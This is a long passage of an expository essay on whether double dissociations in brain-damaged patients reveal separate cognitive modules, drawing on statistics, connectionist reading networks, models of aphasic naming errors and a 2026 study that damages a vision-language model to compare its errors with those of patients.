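Here z₁ and z₂ are the patient's scores, measured in standard deviations from the control average, n is the number of controls, and r is the correlation between the controls' scores on the two tasks. Suppose there are ten controls, and the patient is 0.5 standard deviations below average on Task I and 2.5 below on Task II. If the correlation is 0.8, t is 3.0, which exceeds the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. If the tasks are uncorrelated, t is only 1.3. A gap of two standard deviations is much more unusual when healthy people who do well on one task nearly always do well on the other.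 In 2005, Crawford and Garthwaite published a version of the test that deals better with the uncertainty that comes from a small control group.

*Quantifying dissociations in neuropsychological research* (2003) criticises researchers' habit of judging scores as "high" or "low" by eye, and gives a method for calculating the probability of a double dissociation, given the correlation between the tasks.

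Even a careful test of one patient doesn't account for how many others the researcher tested first. Suppose 200 patients have damage that affects two tasks equally. At the 5 per cent level, about ten will show a significant difference by chance, roughly five in each direction. A researcher who picked the most extreme patient in each direction could report a double dissociation where none exists. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* raises this objection against the whole field, arguing that strong dissociations are rare and may well be statistical aberrations.

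Retesting a patient protects well against an unusually good or bad day, but not against chance in the injury itself. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue from a lesioned network that random damage to a single mechanism can produce a bell curve of outcomes, with lasting differences between patients at its two tails. To judge whether that has happened, researchers need to know how the less extreme patients scored.

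### Proof or evidence?

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone, among the most sceptical writers on double dissociations, argued in 2001 that the method assumes the modularity it is supposed to reveal. To find a dissociation between two modules, a researcher needs pure cases, patients whose damage is confined to one of them. But the researcher's theory determines which additional problems make a case impure. Researchers with rival theories therefore exclude different patients, the list of exclusions keeps growing, and each apparently purer case suggests that some module should be split again. They illustrated this with reading disorders and concluded that the cycle of excluding patients and splitting modules has no natural end.

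Critics were right that patient data cannot establish modularity without prior assumptions, and that a theory explains very little if it adds a module for every patient who doesn't fit. But assuming modules does not guarantee that the data will fit the model, since the results from patient KF contradicted a model that already had separate memory stores. The criticism therefore applies more to using dissociations to count modules than to using them to choose between models that make different predictions.

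Glymour treated the debate as a mathematical problem. He imagined a researcher who sees an endless series of patients and, after each one, guesses the diagram of the normal mind. The method succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right diagram, even if the researcher never knows they have. Besides universality, Glymour assumed that damage deletes boxes or arrows completely, that an ability fails if any part of its route is missing, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up.

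Under these assumptions, data from patients can rule out some diagrams. Suppose people can hear or see a word and can say it or write it, which gives four abilities. If all four go through one central module, a patient who can repeat heard words and copy written ones must have an intact module and intact connections to and from it, and so should have the other two abilities as well. A patient who can repeat and copy but cannot write to dictation would therefore refute the diagram. Patient data still cannot distinguish some diagrams, because a researcher can always add a box where several arrows meet. Glymour also concluded that only the combinations of abilities that occur matter, not whether the data are associations or dissociations.

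Identifying modules from deficits is much harder if damage can be partial and some abilities demand more from a module than others, as Shallice had assumed. If writing to dictation demands the most from the central module, mild damage there would remove that ability and spare the other three, so the patient's deficits would no longer refute any hypothesis. Glymour wrote that, on these assumptions, identifying modules from patterns of deficits alone is "hopeless" unless researchers already know which abilities demand the most from each module.

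This is a serious result, but it applies to researchers who know only which tasks each patient can do. In practice, researchers also have graded scores, reaction times and the form of the errors, and they can estimate a task's difficulty by testing healthy people under pressure. They still don't know how much each task demands of each hidden module, so the extra evidence narrows the possibilities without removing Glymour's problem. Glymour wanted researchers to put more effort into arguing for their claims about difficulty, though he did not think their work was in vain.

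Davies and Max Coltheart, who set out their joint position in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003), reply that critics are attacking a claim hardly anyone makes, that separate modules can be deduced from a double dissociation. No science can deduce a theory from its data, because a theory that explains the data has to go beyond them. The same limit applies to reaction times, yet Davies remarks that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". On this view, researchers infer separate modules as the best available explanation of a double dissociation, and a better explanation could always replace that one.

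Although Chater is usually on the other side, he takes a similar view of practice. He denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle, but thinks evidence from patients can constrain theories case by case. Even a single dissociation can do this if a whole class of models cannot produce it. For instance, some patients can read most real words but not made-up ones, which certain connectionist models of reading have difficulty explaining. The remaining disagreement is about how much a double dissociation should change anyone's mind.

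Davies answers with Bayes' rule, using a cartoon brain that has only two places, left and right. One theory says that a single route handles both tasks, and that it is spread over the whole brain. Davies sets the probability that two patients will show a double dissociation at 0.001 under this theory. The rival theory says that there are two routes. If both are spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. If they are in separate places, it is 0.1 when the two patients have lesions in different places and zero when the lesions are in the same place. Treating all these possibilities as equally likely gives

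(0.001 + (0.1 + 0) / 2) / 2 = 0.0255

for the two-route theory. The double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as probable with two routes as with one. Someone who had given two routes a 1 per cent chance should raise it to about 20 per cent, a large change that still leaves the single route more likely.

If scans show that the lesions are in different places, the ratio roughly doubles, to 50.5. So Teuber's original requirement of different lesion sites was useful even for people who care only about the mind. The increase depends on both patients' brains having the same layout. If the routes were just as likely to have swapped places between the two brains, the scans would add nothing. Coltheart has argued that no fact about the brain could confirm or refute a theory of the mind, because such a theory makes no predictions about locations in the brain. Davies replies that such a theory makes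 no predictions about injured patients either, until researchers add assumptions about how the brain implements the mind. Since cognitive neuropsychologists already rely on those assumptions, they have no good reason to exclude scans.

The figures of 0.001 and 0.1 are illustrations, and the calculation applies to two particular patients, not to the most striking pair from a large clinic. A clinic with 100 patients has 4,950 possible pairs. If a single route produces a double dissociation in one pair out of a thousand, the researcher should expect about five such pairs, so one published pair would hardly favour two routes. If there were two routes in separate places, Davies's figures imply about 250 such pairs. The number of double dissociations in the whole clinic would be strong evidence, but case reports seldom include it.

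## Can a network without separate modules produce a double dissociation?

Unlike the small circuit that Chater and Ganis damaged, brains and large artificial networks probably rely on distributed computation, in which many units take part in each task and each unit takes part in many tasks. In 1988 Tim Shallice wrote that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation from two lesions in "a properly distributed network". Researchers have tested this possibility most thoroughly with reading aloud. Brain damage can disrupt reading in opposite ways, and the task is easy to define for a network, which receives a word's letters and has to produce its sounds.

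### Three disorders of reading

GR, who read "daughter" as "sister", had deep dyslexia. Dyslexia here means a reading disorder that brain damage causes in someone who could already read. GR also confused words that look alike. He once read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably after mistaking it for "symphony". He was as confident in his errors as in his correct answers.

People with deep dyslexia typically cannot read made-up words aloud, and they find abstract words like "justice" harder than concrete ones like "table". Plaut and Shallice point out in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) that box-and-arrow diagrams do not explain why these symptoms nearly always occur together. It is unclear why an injury that makes a patient confuse meanings should also make them confuse "while" with "white". Some researchers suggested that the injury happens to damage several neighbouring components, and others that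 these patients read with the right hemisphere.

KT had a different disorder, surface dyslexia. He could read regular words, which follow the usual rules of English spelling, but often failed on irregular ones like "pint" and "sew". *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) reports that he read all the common regular words and 89 per cent of the rare ones, but only 47 per cent of common irregular words and 26 per cent of rare ones. He also read every nonword (a made-up but pronounceable word like "mave"). About 85 per cent of his errors on irregular words were regularisations, such as reading "sew" as "sue". KT had also lost much of his understanding of words, and said on one test, "bed, bed, I do not know what a bed is".

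WB had phonological dyslexia, roughly the reverse. Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest nonwords. KT was far better than WB at nonwords. If WB read irregular words about as well as other words, then WB was far better than KT at irregular words, and the two patients meet the crossover condition and count against a single component.

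### Two routes or one network

In the dual-route model, readers have two procedures for pronouncing written words. One looks up the stored pronunciation of a known word, and the other applies rules that turn letters into sounds. Both work for "mint", but the rules give the wrong answer for "pint", and "mave" has no stored pronunciation to look up. On this account, KT's injury damaged the lookup procedure and WB's damaged the rules. KT's lookup procedure must have partly survived, because the rules alone would have got nearly all the irregular words wrong.

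Many versions of the model split lookup into two routes, one that passes through the word's meaning and a direct one that bypasses it. They usually treat the route through meaning as too slow to influence skilled reading.

In 1989 Seidenberg and McClelland challenged the need for two procedures. They trained a single connectionist network, with 200 intermediate units between letters and sounds, on 2,897 one-syllable words. It had no word list or explicit rules, only connections whose weights changed slightly after each round of training. After about 150,000 presentations it pronounced all but 77 of the words correctly, and most of its errors were on rare irregular words.

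But the network was bad at nonwords. It got 59 per cent right on one list and 51 per cent on another, compared with 94 and 89 per cent for skilled readers. Seidenberg and McClelland replied that the critics had scored the network more strictly than the people, but the difference in scoring could not account for the whole gap. To supporters of the dual-route model, the obvious explanation was that the network had learned something like a lookup procedure and still lacked the rules.

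Plaut and colleagues blamed the way the network represented spelling. Its letter units responded to groups of three letters, so "gave" activated units for groups such as "gav" and "ave". Learning about a letter in one group did not carry over well to other groups, and an unfamiliar word like "mave" contains new groups. They replaced these units with separate sets for the consonants before the vowel, the vowel itself and the consonants after it. The "m" in "mave" then activated the same unit as the "m" in "mint".

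This largely solved the problem. One of the new networks learned all but nine of 2,998 words, and early in its training it read 96.5 per cent of the first list of nonwords correctly. The poor results of 1989 therefore came from the choice of letter units, not because a single network is generally unable to read both kinds of word.

Plaut and colleagues tested whether training had unintentionally divided the network into two procedures. They removed the intermediate units one at a time from a later version of the network and recorded which items were affected. Units that mattered for more irregular words also tended to matter for more nonwords, with a correlation of 0.71, so the same units were handling both. If the network had divided itself, units that mattered for many irregular words should have mattered for few nonwords.

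### A division of labour

A network that reads everything while intact does not yet explain KT or WB. Seidenberg and McClelland had proposed a larger framework, now known as the triangle model, in which spelling, sound and meaning are connected. A reader can go from spelling to sound directly or through meaning, and both pathways influence every pronunciation. The direct pathway is not restricted to regular words.

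In the triangle model, WB's disorder results from severe damage to the direct pathway. The patient reads through meaning, and so can read words but not "mave", which has no meaning. Plaut and colleagues argued that their network would show this pattern, but they did not simulate the pathway through meaning in any detail.

KT's reading was harder to explain. Plaut and colleagues first tried damaging the direct pathway by adding random noise to the weights between the letters and the intermediate units. The table compares KT with a network that had enough noise to match his score on common irregular words.

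| | KT | Damaged network |
|---|---|---|
| Common regular words correct | 100% | 65% |
| Rare regular words correct | 89% | 60% |
| Common irregular words correct | 47% | 46% |
| Rare irregular words correct | 26% | 38% |
| Nonwords correct | 100% | 60% |
| Regularisations, as a share of errors on irregular words | about 85% | 32% |

Milder damage reasonably matched the reading of MP, a patient who could still read 73 per cent of rare irregular words. But no amount of damage to this pathway reproduced KT's combination of perfect nonword reading and very poor reading of irregular words. By the time the network had lost half the common irregular words, it had lost many of the others too.

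Plaut and colleagues then tried another explanation, that KT's direct pathway was undamaged but had never learned to read every word without help. They trained a new network with an extra signal that stood in for the pathway through meaning and pushed the network's sound units towards the right answer. The signal grew stronger as training went on and was stronger for common words. They also made every weight shrink slightly unless the network's errors kept pushing it up.

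A network learns from its errors, so when the extra signal corrects an error, the direct pathway changes less. Irregular words are affected most, because they need large weights to override the usual pronunciation, and those weights shrink once the signal has removed the error that maintained them. Regular words and nonwords are affected less because they rely on many small weights that support one another. With the signal on, the network read all the test words correctly after 200 passes through the training words, and its accuracy on them did not show that the direct pathway was later getting worse at irregular ones.

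When Plaut and colleagues removed the signal after 400 training passes, the network's scores resembled MP's. When they removed it after 2,000, the scores resembled KT's. In both cases, regularisations made up a larger share of the network's errors than of the patient's. The two simulations had the same lesion, the complete loss of help from meaning, and differed only in how much training the network had received before it.

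On either model, KT and WB are evidence of at least two components, but the models differ in what those components do. The dual-route model divides the work between known words and rules, while the triangle model divides it between mapping spelling to sound and mapping spelling to meaning. If the triangle model is right, it would be wrong to infer from these patients that the mind has one module for irregular words and another for nonwords.

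Some evidence favours the triangle model. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean, and most patients whose reading has been studied in detail find irregular words harder to read as that knowledge fades. The dual-route model does not predict this, because direct lookup should survive the loss of meaning. Its supporters could answer that the disease also damages tissue that stores the pronunciations, which would make this another misleading association, like Gerstmann syndrome. But healthy readers are especially slow to read aloud rare irregular words with abstract meanings, which suggests that meaning normally helps people read rare irregular words.

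Other patients are difficult to explain with the triangle model. DRN had lost the meanings of many uncommon words but still read uncommon irregular words almost perfectly, with only two or three reported regularisations, such as "show" for "shoe". The dual-route model would predict this if direct lookup had survived. Plaut and colleagues suggested that DRN's direct pathway had learned to work with little help from meaning, but acknowledged that this "post-hoc interpretation" needed independent evidence.

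This is a serious weakness. If KT reads irregular words badly, proponents of the triangle model can say that he had relied heavily on meaning, and if DRN reads them well, they can say that DRN had not. Dual-route theorists have some freedom too, since they can choose how much of KT's lookup procedure survived. But their assumption is about the injury, while the triangle model's is about how the patient read before it, which tests after the injury cannot measure directly. Researchers could test the triangle model's assumption by measuring how much healthy older people rely on meaning when they read, then checking whether greater reliance predicts a greater loss of irregular words in those who develop semantic dementia.

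### A network that reads through meaning

The triangle model has two pathways, so it does not answer Shallice's question about double dissociations within a single distributed system. Networks that read only through meaning are a better test. Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice built one in 1991 to explain deep dyslexia. It learned 40 short words, whose meanings were made up of features such as "has legs" and "found on farms".

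The letters activate a layer of intermediate units, which produce a rough first version of the meaning. The meaning units then exchange signals with another group, the clean-up units. Over several steps, this loop pulls the rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned, a stable pattern called an attractor.

This arrangement explains why patients like GR make several kinds of error. "Cat" and "cot" share letters, so their first rough patterns are similar, and damage can send one word to the other's attractor. "Cat" and "dog" have similar meanings, so a distorted pattern for one can also settle on the other. Hinton and Shallice found that lesions almost anywhere in the network produced more visual errors, semantic errors and mixed errors, such as "rat" for "cat", than expected by chance. So a patient who makes all three need not have three separate injuries. Unlike most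 associations between symptoms, this one is informative, because we have a model of how a single lesion could cause it.

Plaut and Shallice extended the network to 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs with similar spellings such as "tart" and "tact", and added a second stage that turned meaning into sounds. They gave the concrete words more features, following an earlier theory that people can say more about concrete things. They then removed connections at random, repeating each kind of lesion 50 times. The table shows the average results for two lesions beside the scores of two patients, which Bullinaria reports.

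| | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 20% of input connections removed | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network, 70% of connections to clean-up units removed | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |

Removing some of the input connections, which run from the letters to the intermediate units, degrades the network's first version of every word's meaning. A concrete word has enough features to drive the clean-up units strongly, so those units can often repair its meaning. An abstract word has few features, so the clean-up units repair less of the damage and the network is more likely to get the word wrong.

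Damage to the clean-up system has the opposite effect because concrete words depend on it more. In the intact network, concrete words turned most clean-up units almost fully on or off, but abstract words left many of them near the halfway point, where they contributed little. The effect appeared only when the damage was severe. With 20 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units removed, the network still read concrete and abstract words almost equally well (78.9 and 78.8 per cent correct).

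CAV was the only patient known at the time to read abstract words better than concrete ones, and his reading was very poor at first. Both facts fit a model in which only severe damage to one part of the system produces this pattern. He also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, so his problem probably lay in the system for meaning and not just in reading. The network matches the size of the patients' effects less closely, especially for PW, whose advantage for concrete words was about twice the network's.

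These average results meet the crossover condition, so the dissociation is not a resource artefact. The network with damaged input connections did better on concrete words and worse on abstract words than the one with damaged clean-up connections. But both kinds of word use the input connections and the clean-up units, so the network has no separate module for either kind.

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined the individual lesions behind such averages. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) summarises his findings. Damage near the input mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up system mainly impaired concrete words. But random damage in either place sometimes had the opposite effect, depending on which connections it removed. Two simulated patients could therefore have the same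 kind of lesion in the same place and still show opposite deficits.

The averages show that two parts of a system can matter to different degrees for two tasks even if neither part is devoted to a single task. The scatter suggests that damage to just one part can also produce opposite deficits by chance.

Hinton and Shallice had already found an accident of this kind. After one type of lesion to the clean-up system, their network still read 75 per cent of its food words but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in a patient might propose a module for food. The effect disappeared when they gave the same lesion to a second network trained from different starting weights.

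### Do larger networks behave differently?

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, suspected that such accidents happen mainly in small networks. They trained a network with eight input units, 16 intermediate units and eight outputs to copy strings of eight ones and zeros. If the first four digits were all the same, however, the network had to flip each of the last three, turning ones into zeros and zeros into ones. The copying rule covered 224 strings and this exception covered 32.

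Removing one intermediate unit caused errors on 0.9 per cent of the strings that followed the rule and 50 per cent of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50 per cent of the rule-following strings and 25 per cent of the exceptions. This is a fairly weak double dissociation within one network. Bullinaria and Chater traced it to a few units with unusually large effects on the output. These units had no identifiable function of their own, so the dissociation did not reveal two separate functions. When Bullinaria and Chater instead weakened all the weights together, the network got nearly all the exceptions wrong but still applied the rule.

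They also found that their statistical test was unreliable. Even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, showed apparent dissociations. In 10,000 of these networks, differences that should have occurred about once by chance occurred 85 times. The test probably failed because it treats errors as independent, while a single connection can cause many errors.

Bullinaria describes what he and Chater found in 1995 when they moved to larger networks. The double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single ones in which regular items survived better than irregular items. The reason lies in how a unit adds up its input. Suppose that an output unit must receive a total of at least 2.2 to give the right answer, and that a regular item supplies 8 while an irregular one supplies 4. If the total comes from many small contributions, removing connections at random reduces it roughly in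 proportion:

new total ≈ (share of connections left) × old total

With half the connections left, the totals fall to 4 and 2, so only the irregular item fails. With a quarter left, both fail, and no amount of damage makes the regular item fail alone.

In a small network, the total of 8 might consist of one connection that contributes 10 and several others that together contribute −2. Losing the first connection leaves −2, so the network fails on the regular item. The irregular item may not depend on that connection at all. Bullinaria found that avoiding such effects can take tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task strictly requires.

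Regular items start with larger totals because training on one regular item also helps the others. Training on "dint" strengthens connections used for "tint", while training on "pint" weakens some of them. But frequent training also increases an item's total, and irregular words in English tend to be common. In 1993 Virginia Marchman trained a network on the past tenses of English verbs, presenting some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Damaging the network then impaired the regular verbs more than the irregular ones. Bullinaria argues that Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

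He therefore concludes that a large, fully distributed network shows only single dissociations if researchers control for frequency and similar factors. He found an exception when he dropped those controls and trained a network on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones. Light damage then hurt performance more on the regular items, and heavy damage hurt it more on the irregular ones. Because removing units and removing connections took effect at different rates, he could choose an amount of each that produced a true crossover.

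This requires a careful balance, but Bullinaria points out that language may provide it. Irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of use unless people say them often, so irregularity and frequency tend to go together. He also warns that relearning after an injury could strengthen a dissociation or even reverse it. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a copy of the 1996 reading network and retrained it to study whether recovery contributes to the patterns seen in patients.

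This confound doesn't explain KT's results, because he did worse on irregular words than on regular ones of similar frequency. It could more easily explain WB's results, since nobody has practised reading a nonword. But Bullinaria reports that damaging single-route models of reading can produce effects like surface dyslexia but not like phonological dyslexia. If that holds generally, WB's results are still good evidence for a second pathway, whatever that pathway does.

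Bullinaria had a different reply to Plaut's network. He accepted its average results, because the input connections and the clean-up system contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether to call these two parts modules. They are not modules for concrete and abstract words, but the clean-up system probably qualifies as a module in the looser sense that cognitive neuropsychologists use, because a lesion can impair it separately. It would then be correct to infer two components from the double dissociation, but wrong to infer that one is for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

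The individual lesions that went against the average are a weaker challenge to Bullinaria's position. Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten clean-up units and ten intermediate units between letters and meaning, which is very few by his standard. The network's small size is less likely to explain the averages, because they combine many random lesions and a second network with a different design gave similar results.

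### A network with fewer parts

Malharin and colleagues tested whether opposite deficits would still appear in a network with fewer places for a division of labour to develop. Their network had only letter units and meaning units, with no intermediate or clean-up units. One set of connections ran from the letter units to the meaning units, and another linked the meaning units to one another.

They trained ten versions of the network on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until it was equally accurate on both kinds, then made ten copies of each version, for a total of 100 simulated patients. They removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections and measured how far the meaning the network produced was from the correct one.

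When Malharin and colleagues damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, almost all did worse on concrete words. They concluded that the first result was a double dissociation without modularity, and that the second showed a partial division of labour even in this simple network.

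Their definition of a double dissociation requires only that some patients do worse on one kind of word and others on the other kind. This does not guarantee a crossover. Suppose one simulated patient's meanings are off by 2.0 for concrete words and 2.4 for abstract ones, while another's are off by 1.8 and 1.7. They have opposite deficits, but the second is more accurate on both kinds of word, so the first may just have more damage to the same component.

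Some pairs among the 100 probably do cross over, because their scores scatter instead of falling along a single line. But Malharin and colleagues did not test any pair for a crossover, and they write that no network deviated greatly from the others. Their results show that random damage to one set of connections can shift relative performance in either direction, but not that it can produce a contrast as large as the one between PW and CAV.

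Their error measure also makes the two kinds of word hard to compare. They used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the actual and correct patterns. If damage silenced every meaning unit, a word with 16 features would have an error of √16, or 4, and a word with four features an error of 2, although both meanings would be completely lost. The measure could therefore exaggerate the deficits for concrete words, which have more features, but it cannot explain why most patients with damaged letter connections did worse on abstract words.

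Bullinaria's concern about size applies here too. A four-letter word activates only four of the letter units, so each meaning unit receives at most four active signals directly from the spelling, and losing one could matter a great deal. The meaning units are also connected to one another and so have more sources of input. Damage to those connections produced less scatter and hardly any opposite deficits, as expected if the scatter came from relying on too few connections.

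A stronger test would use many units for each letter, score the words the network produces, and look for large crossovers between individual patients. If the opposite deficits shrank as the number of units grew, they would be artefacts of small network size, like those in Bullinaria and Chater's networks. If they stayed large, they would be the counterexample Shallice had not yet seen in 1988.

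## Do naming errors after brain damage confirm the stages of speaking?

Slips by healthy speakers suggested that people choose a word (lexical selection) and then retrieve its sounds (phonological encoding). Researchers usually look for the same two steps in people with aphasia by asking them to name pictures, because the tester then knows which word the patient was trying to say. The Philadelphia Naming Test, for example, uses 175 drawings of familiar objects. The table shows the main types of response to a picture of a cat.

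| Response | Type | Healthy speakers | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Correct | 96.9% | 0% |
| "dog" | Semantic error | 1.2% | 1% |
| "mat" | Formal error | 0.1% | 9% |
| "rat" | Mixed error | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| "log" | Unrelated word | 0.3% | 10% |
| "lat" | Nonword | 0% | 80% |

The last column gives estimates of what people would say if they strung sounds together by the rules of English without using their knowledge of words. To get these figures, researchers replaced the first sounds of words at random, which produced another real word about a fifth of the time. They also paired patients' errors with the wrong pictures to see how often a word and a picture would be related by chance.

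Dell and colleagues (1997), in *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*, proposed that the errors of people with aphasia lie on a continuum between these two columns. They called this the continuity thesis. If it is right, a model of normal speech should produce a patient's errors once its connections are weak enough.

### How the model names a cat

The model is the single-word version of Dell's spreading-activation network, with units for semantic features as well as for words and sounds. Dell, Lawler and colleagues (2004), in *Models of errors of omission in aphasic naming*, give the rule that updates each unit:

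A(j, t) = A(j, t−1) × (1 − d) + Σ w(i, j) × A(i, t−1) + noise

At each time step, a unit's activation is what remains from the previous step after decay at rate d, plus the input from each connected unit multiplied by the connection's weight w, plus random noise. To name a cat, the model adds 10 to the activation of each of the cat's semantic features, lets activation spread for eight steps and selects the most active word. It then adds 100 to that word's activation, lets activation spread for another eight steps and selects the most active first consonant, vowel and last consonant.

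A simplified calculation shows why weak connections cause errors. Suppose that d is 0.6, that "cat" has ten semantic features and that "dog" shares three of them. Without feedback or noise, a word's activation after eight steps would be

8 × 0.4⁷ × 10 × (number of active features) × s

where s is the weight of the connections between meanings and words. With a healthy weight of 0.04, "cat" ends at 0.052 and "dog" at 0.016. With a weight of 0.005, they end at 0.0066 and 0.0020. The noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.01 at every step, so it easily swamps the second difference but not the first.

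In the 1997 model, all connections had the same weight, and damage either reduced that weight or made activation decay faster throughout the network. This made it hard to explain patients who made almost only one kind of error. *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production* (Foygel and Dell, 2000) therefore replaced the adjustable global weight and decay rate with two separate weights, s for the connections between meanings and words and p for those between words and sounds.

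Lowering s mainly affects lexical selection, so the model produces the wrong word, such as "dog", "rat" or "log". Semantic errors do not keep increasing as s falls, because at very low values the noise also hides the small advantage that "dog" has over "log", and more of the errors are unrelated words. Lowering p mainly affects phonological encoding. The model usually selects "cat" but gets one of its sounds wrong, which typically produces a nonword and occasionally a real word like "mat". Formal errors can therefore come from either step.

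### Fitting a patient

To fit the model to a patient, researchers search for the values of s and p that make the patient's responses most probable. In one example from *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, by Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, the best values were 0.005 for s and 0.018 for p, compared with a normal range of 0.04 to 0.06.

| | Patient | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 21% |
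| Semantic errors | 7% | 12% |
| Formal errors | 15% | 19% |
| Mixed errors | 2% | 3% |
| Unrelated words | 29% | 20% |
| Nonwords | 26% | 26% |

The typical discrepancy here (the root mean square) is 4.5 percentage points, worse than the average of 2.3 points in a group of 103 patients.

The basic model always produces an answer, but many patients sometimes say nothing or just describe the picture. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* describes a common solution, which is to spread these responses over the five error types in proportion to the patient's other errors. Dell and colleagues instead compared several explanations of silence, using 14 sets of results from patients who often failed to answer. The most successful models treated silences as largely independent of spoken errors. Patients may fall silent because no word becomes active enough to reach a threshold.

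In 2006 Myrna Schwartz and colleagues fitted the model to 94 people with long-standing aphasia, not selected for any particular kind of error. It explained 94.5 per cent of the variance in their response patterns, which is impressive for a model with two adjustable numbers. But part of that variance comes from differences in how many pictures people named correctly, and almost any model with adjustable damage could match those differences. A better test of separate weights is whether the model can distinguish patients who are equally accurate but make different errors.

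Another good test is to predict performance on a task that was not used to fit the model. After fitting s and p to a patient's naming errors, researchers can use the patient's repetition of nonwords to set a third weight, for a direct route from hearing to speech, and then predict how well the patient will repeat real words. For the patient in the table, the model predicted 98 per cent correct and the patient scored 97. The patient could evidently produce most words when there was no need to retrieve them from meaning.

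### Does a good fit support the theory?

Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, argued that the 1997 model fitted its own data poorly. Even with an automatic search for better settings, it could not account for 5 of the original 21 patients. They added that even a good fit would not have established interactive processing or the continuity thesis, because nobody had tested the model against enough rival models or tasks. Dell and colleagues (2000) replied in *The role of computational models in neuropsychological investigations of language* that this analysis was "completely at odds with current practice" in psychological modelling. They reported that their original claims still held when they used Ruml and Caramazza's settings.

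Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003), in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*, followed up with a study of 50 Italian patients. They used a computer search to build a small artificial vocabulary with the same chances of each kind of error as Italian. The resulting model matched healthy Italian speakers almost perfectly, but every version of the damage they tested failed to reproduce important features of the patients' errors. Foygel and Dell's model did as well without feedback as with it. Ruml and colleagues also rejected the continuity thesis, because some patients were badly impaired but their errors were not random.

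Researchers can choose the model's vocabulary as well as adjust its two weights, so a good fit partly reflects their choice of vocabulary. The 1997 model used two tiny networks, and only one of them, used for 10 per cent of trials, contained a mixed neighbour like "rat". Mixed errors could therefore never exceed 10 per cent of responses, however the researchers damaged the model. When later work suggested that the model produced too few mixed errors, its designers doubled the chance of making one at random, from 0.004 to 0.008. They reported this small change openly.

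Rapp and Goldrick (2000), in *Discreteness and interactivity in spoken word production*, compared five theories, ranging from strictly separate steps to strong interaction. They favoured limited interaction, in which activation flows both ways between words and sounds but does not return from words to meanings. Limited interaction more easily explains patients who make nearly all their errors at one level, because damage to one level of a strongly interactive network tends to disrupt the others.

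Even limited feedback may be unnecessary. *Comprehension-based versus production-internal feedback in planning spoken words* reports that WEAVER++, a model with no backward connections in its system for producing word forms, can also explain lexical bias and the high rate of mixed errors. So far, patients' naming errors have not settled the dispute about feedback that began with normal slips. All these models include lexical selection and phonological encoding, so comparing them cannot show whether speakers have these two steps.

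### Two weights and two sets of lesions

Researchers can use lesions to check the distinction between s and p without relying only on how well the model fits. Among the 103 patients, the two weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Some patients had a high s and a low p, and others had the reverse, so a single scale of severity could not explain their errors.

Dell and colleagues then looked for brain areas where damage was associated with a low value of either weight. For p, these areas were mainly around the border between the parietal and frontal lobes, and in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath them. For s, they were spread over the front of the temporal lobe, the frontal lobe and the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. About a third of the area linked to p was also linked to s. But patients with larger lesions tended to have a lower s, and the overlap disappeared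 when the researchers controlled for lesion size.

These results are good evidence that errors in choosing words and errors in producing their sounds have partly different causes, but weaker evidence that each weight measures one step of the model. The areas linked to s are so widespread that Dell and colleagues questioned whether s represents a single function. A low s might result from damaged knowledge of meanings or from difficulty controlling the search for a word. Patients with apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning speech movements, tended to have a low p, so some of the errors that lower p may arise after phonological encoding. The areas linked to p also largely excluded Wernicke's area, where many researchers think the brain stores the sounds of words.

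### A model that nobody built to have two stages

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) call the evidence from models like Dell's circular. The designers gave the network separate connections for meaning and sound, so, as expected, weakening the meaning connections disrupts word choice and weakening the sound connections disrupts sounds. A model built with two stages is therefore not independent evidence that people speak in two stages.

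This criticism is right about independence, but the earlier tests still have some value. A network with two stages built in can still fail to fit patients or to predict how well they repeat words, and it did fail with some patients. A successful fit shows that two stages can explain the data, but to show that they are necessary, researchers would also have to show that good models without them fail.

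Yang and colleagues tried a different approach with LLaVA 1.6, a 2024 vision-language model that was not designed as a theory of speaking. It writes its answers in fragments of words, and Yang and colleagues argue that it has competition between word meanings but no phonological encoding. They inferred that damage should make it resemble patients in errors of lexical selection but not in errors that depend on sound.

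They showed LLaVA the same 175 pictures and asked for a one-word answer. To damage the model, they chose one of its 40 layers and multiplied the weights of 10 to 100 per cent of the units there by random amounts. They repeated this with 50 sets of random numbers, for about 37 million naming attempts in total. They compared the model's answers with more than 165,000 responses from 88 people with aphasia after a stroke. An automatic classifier sorted the model's answers into eight categories, including one for nonwords that resemble the target word and another for neologisms, which do not.

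Earlier models had mostly matched the overall proportions of errors. Yang and colleagues asked whether the model made a particular error most often on the same pictures as patients did.

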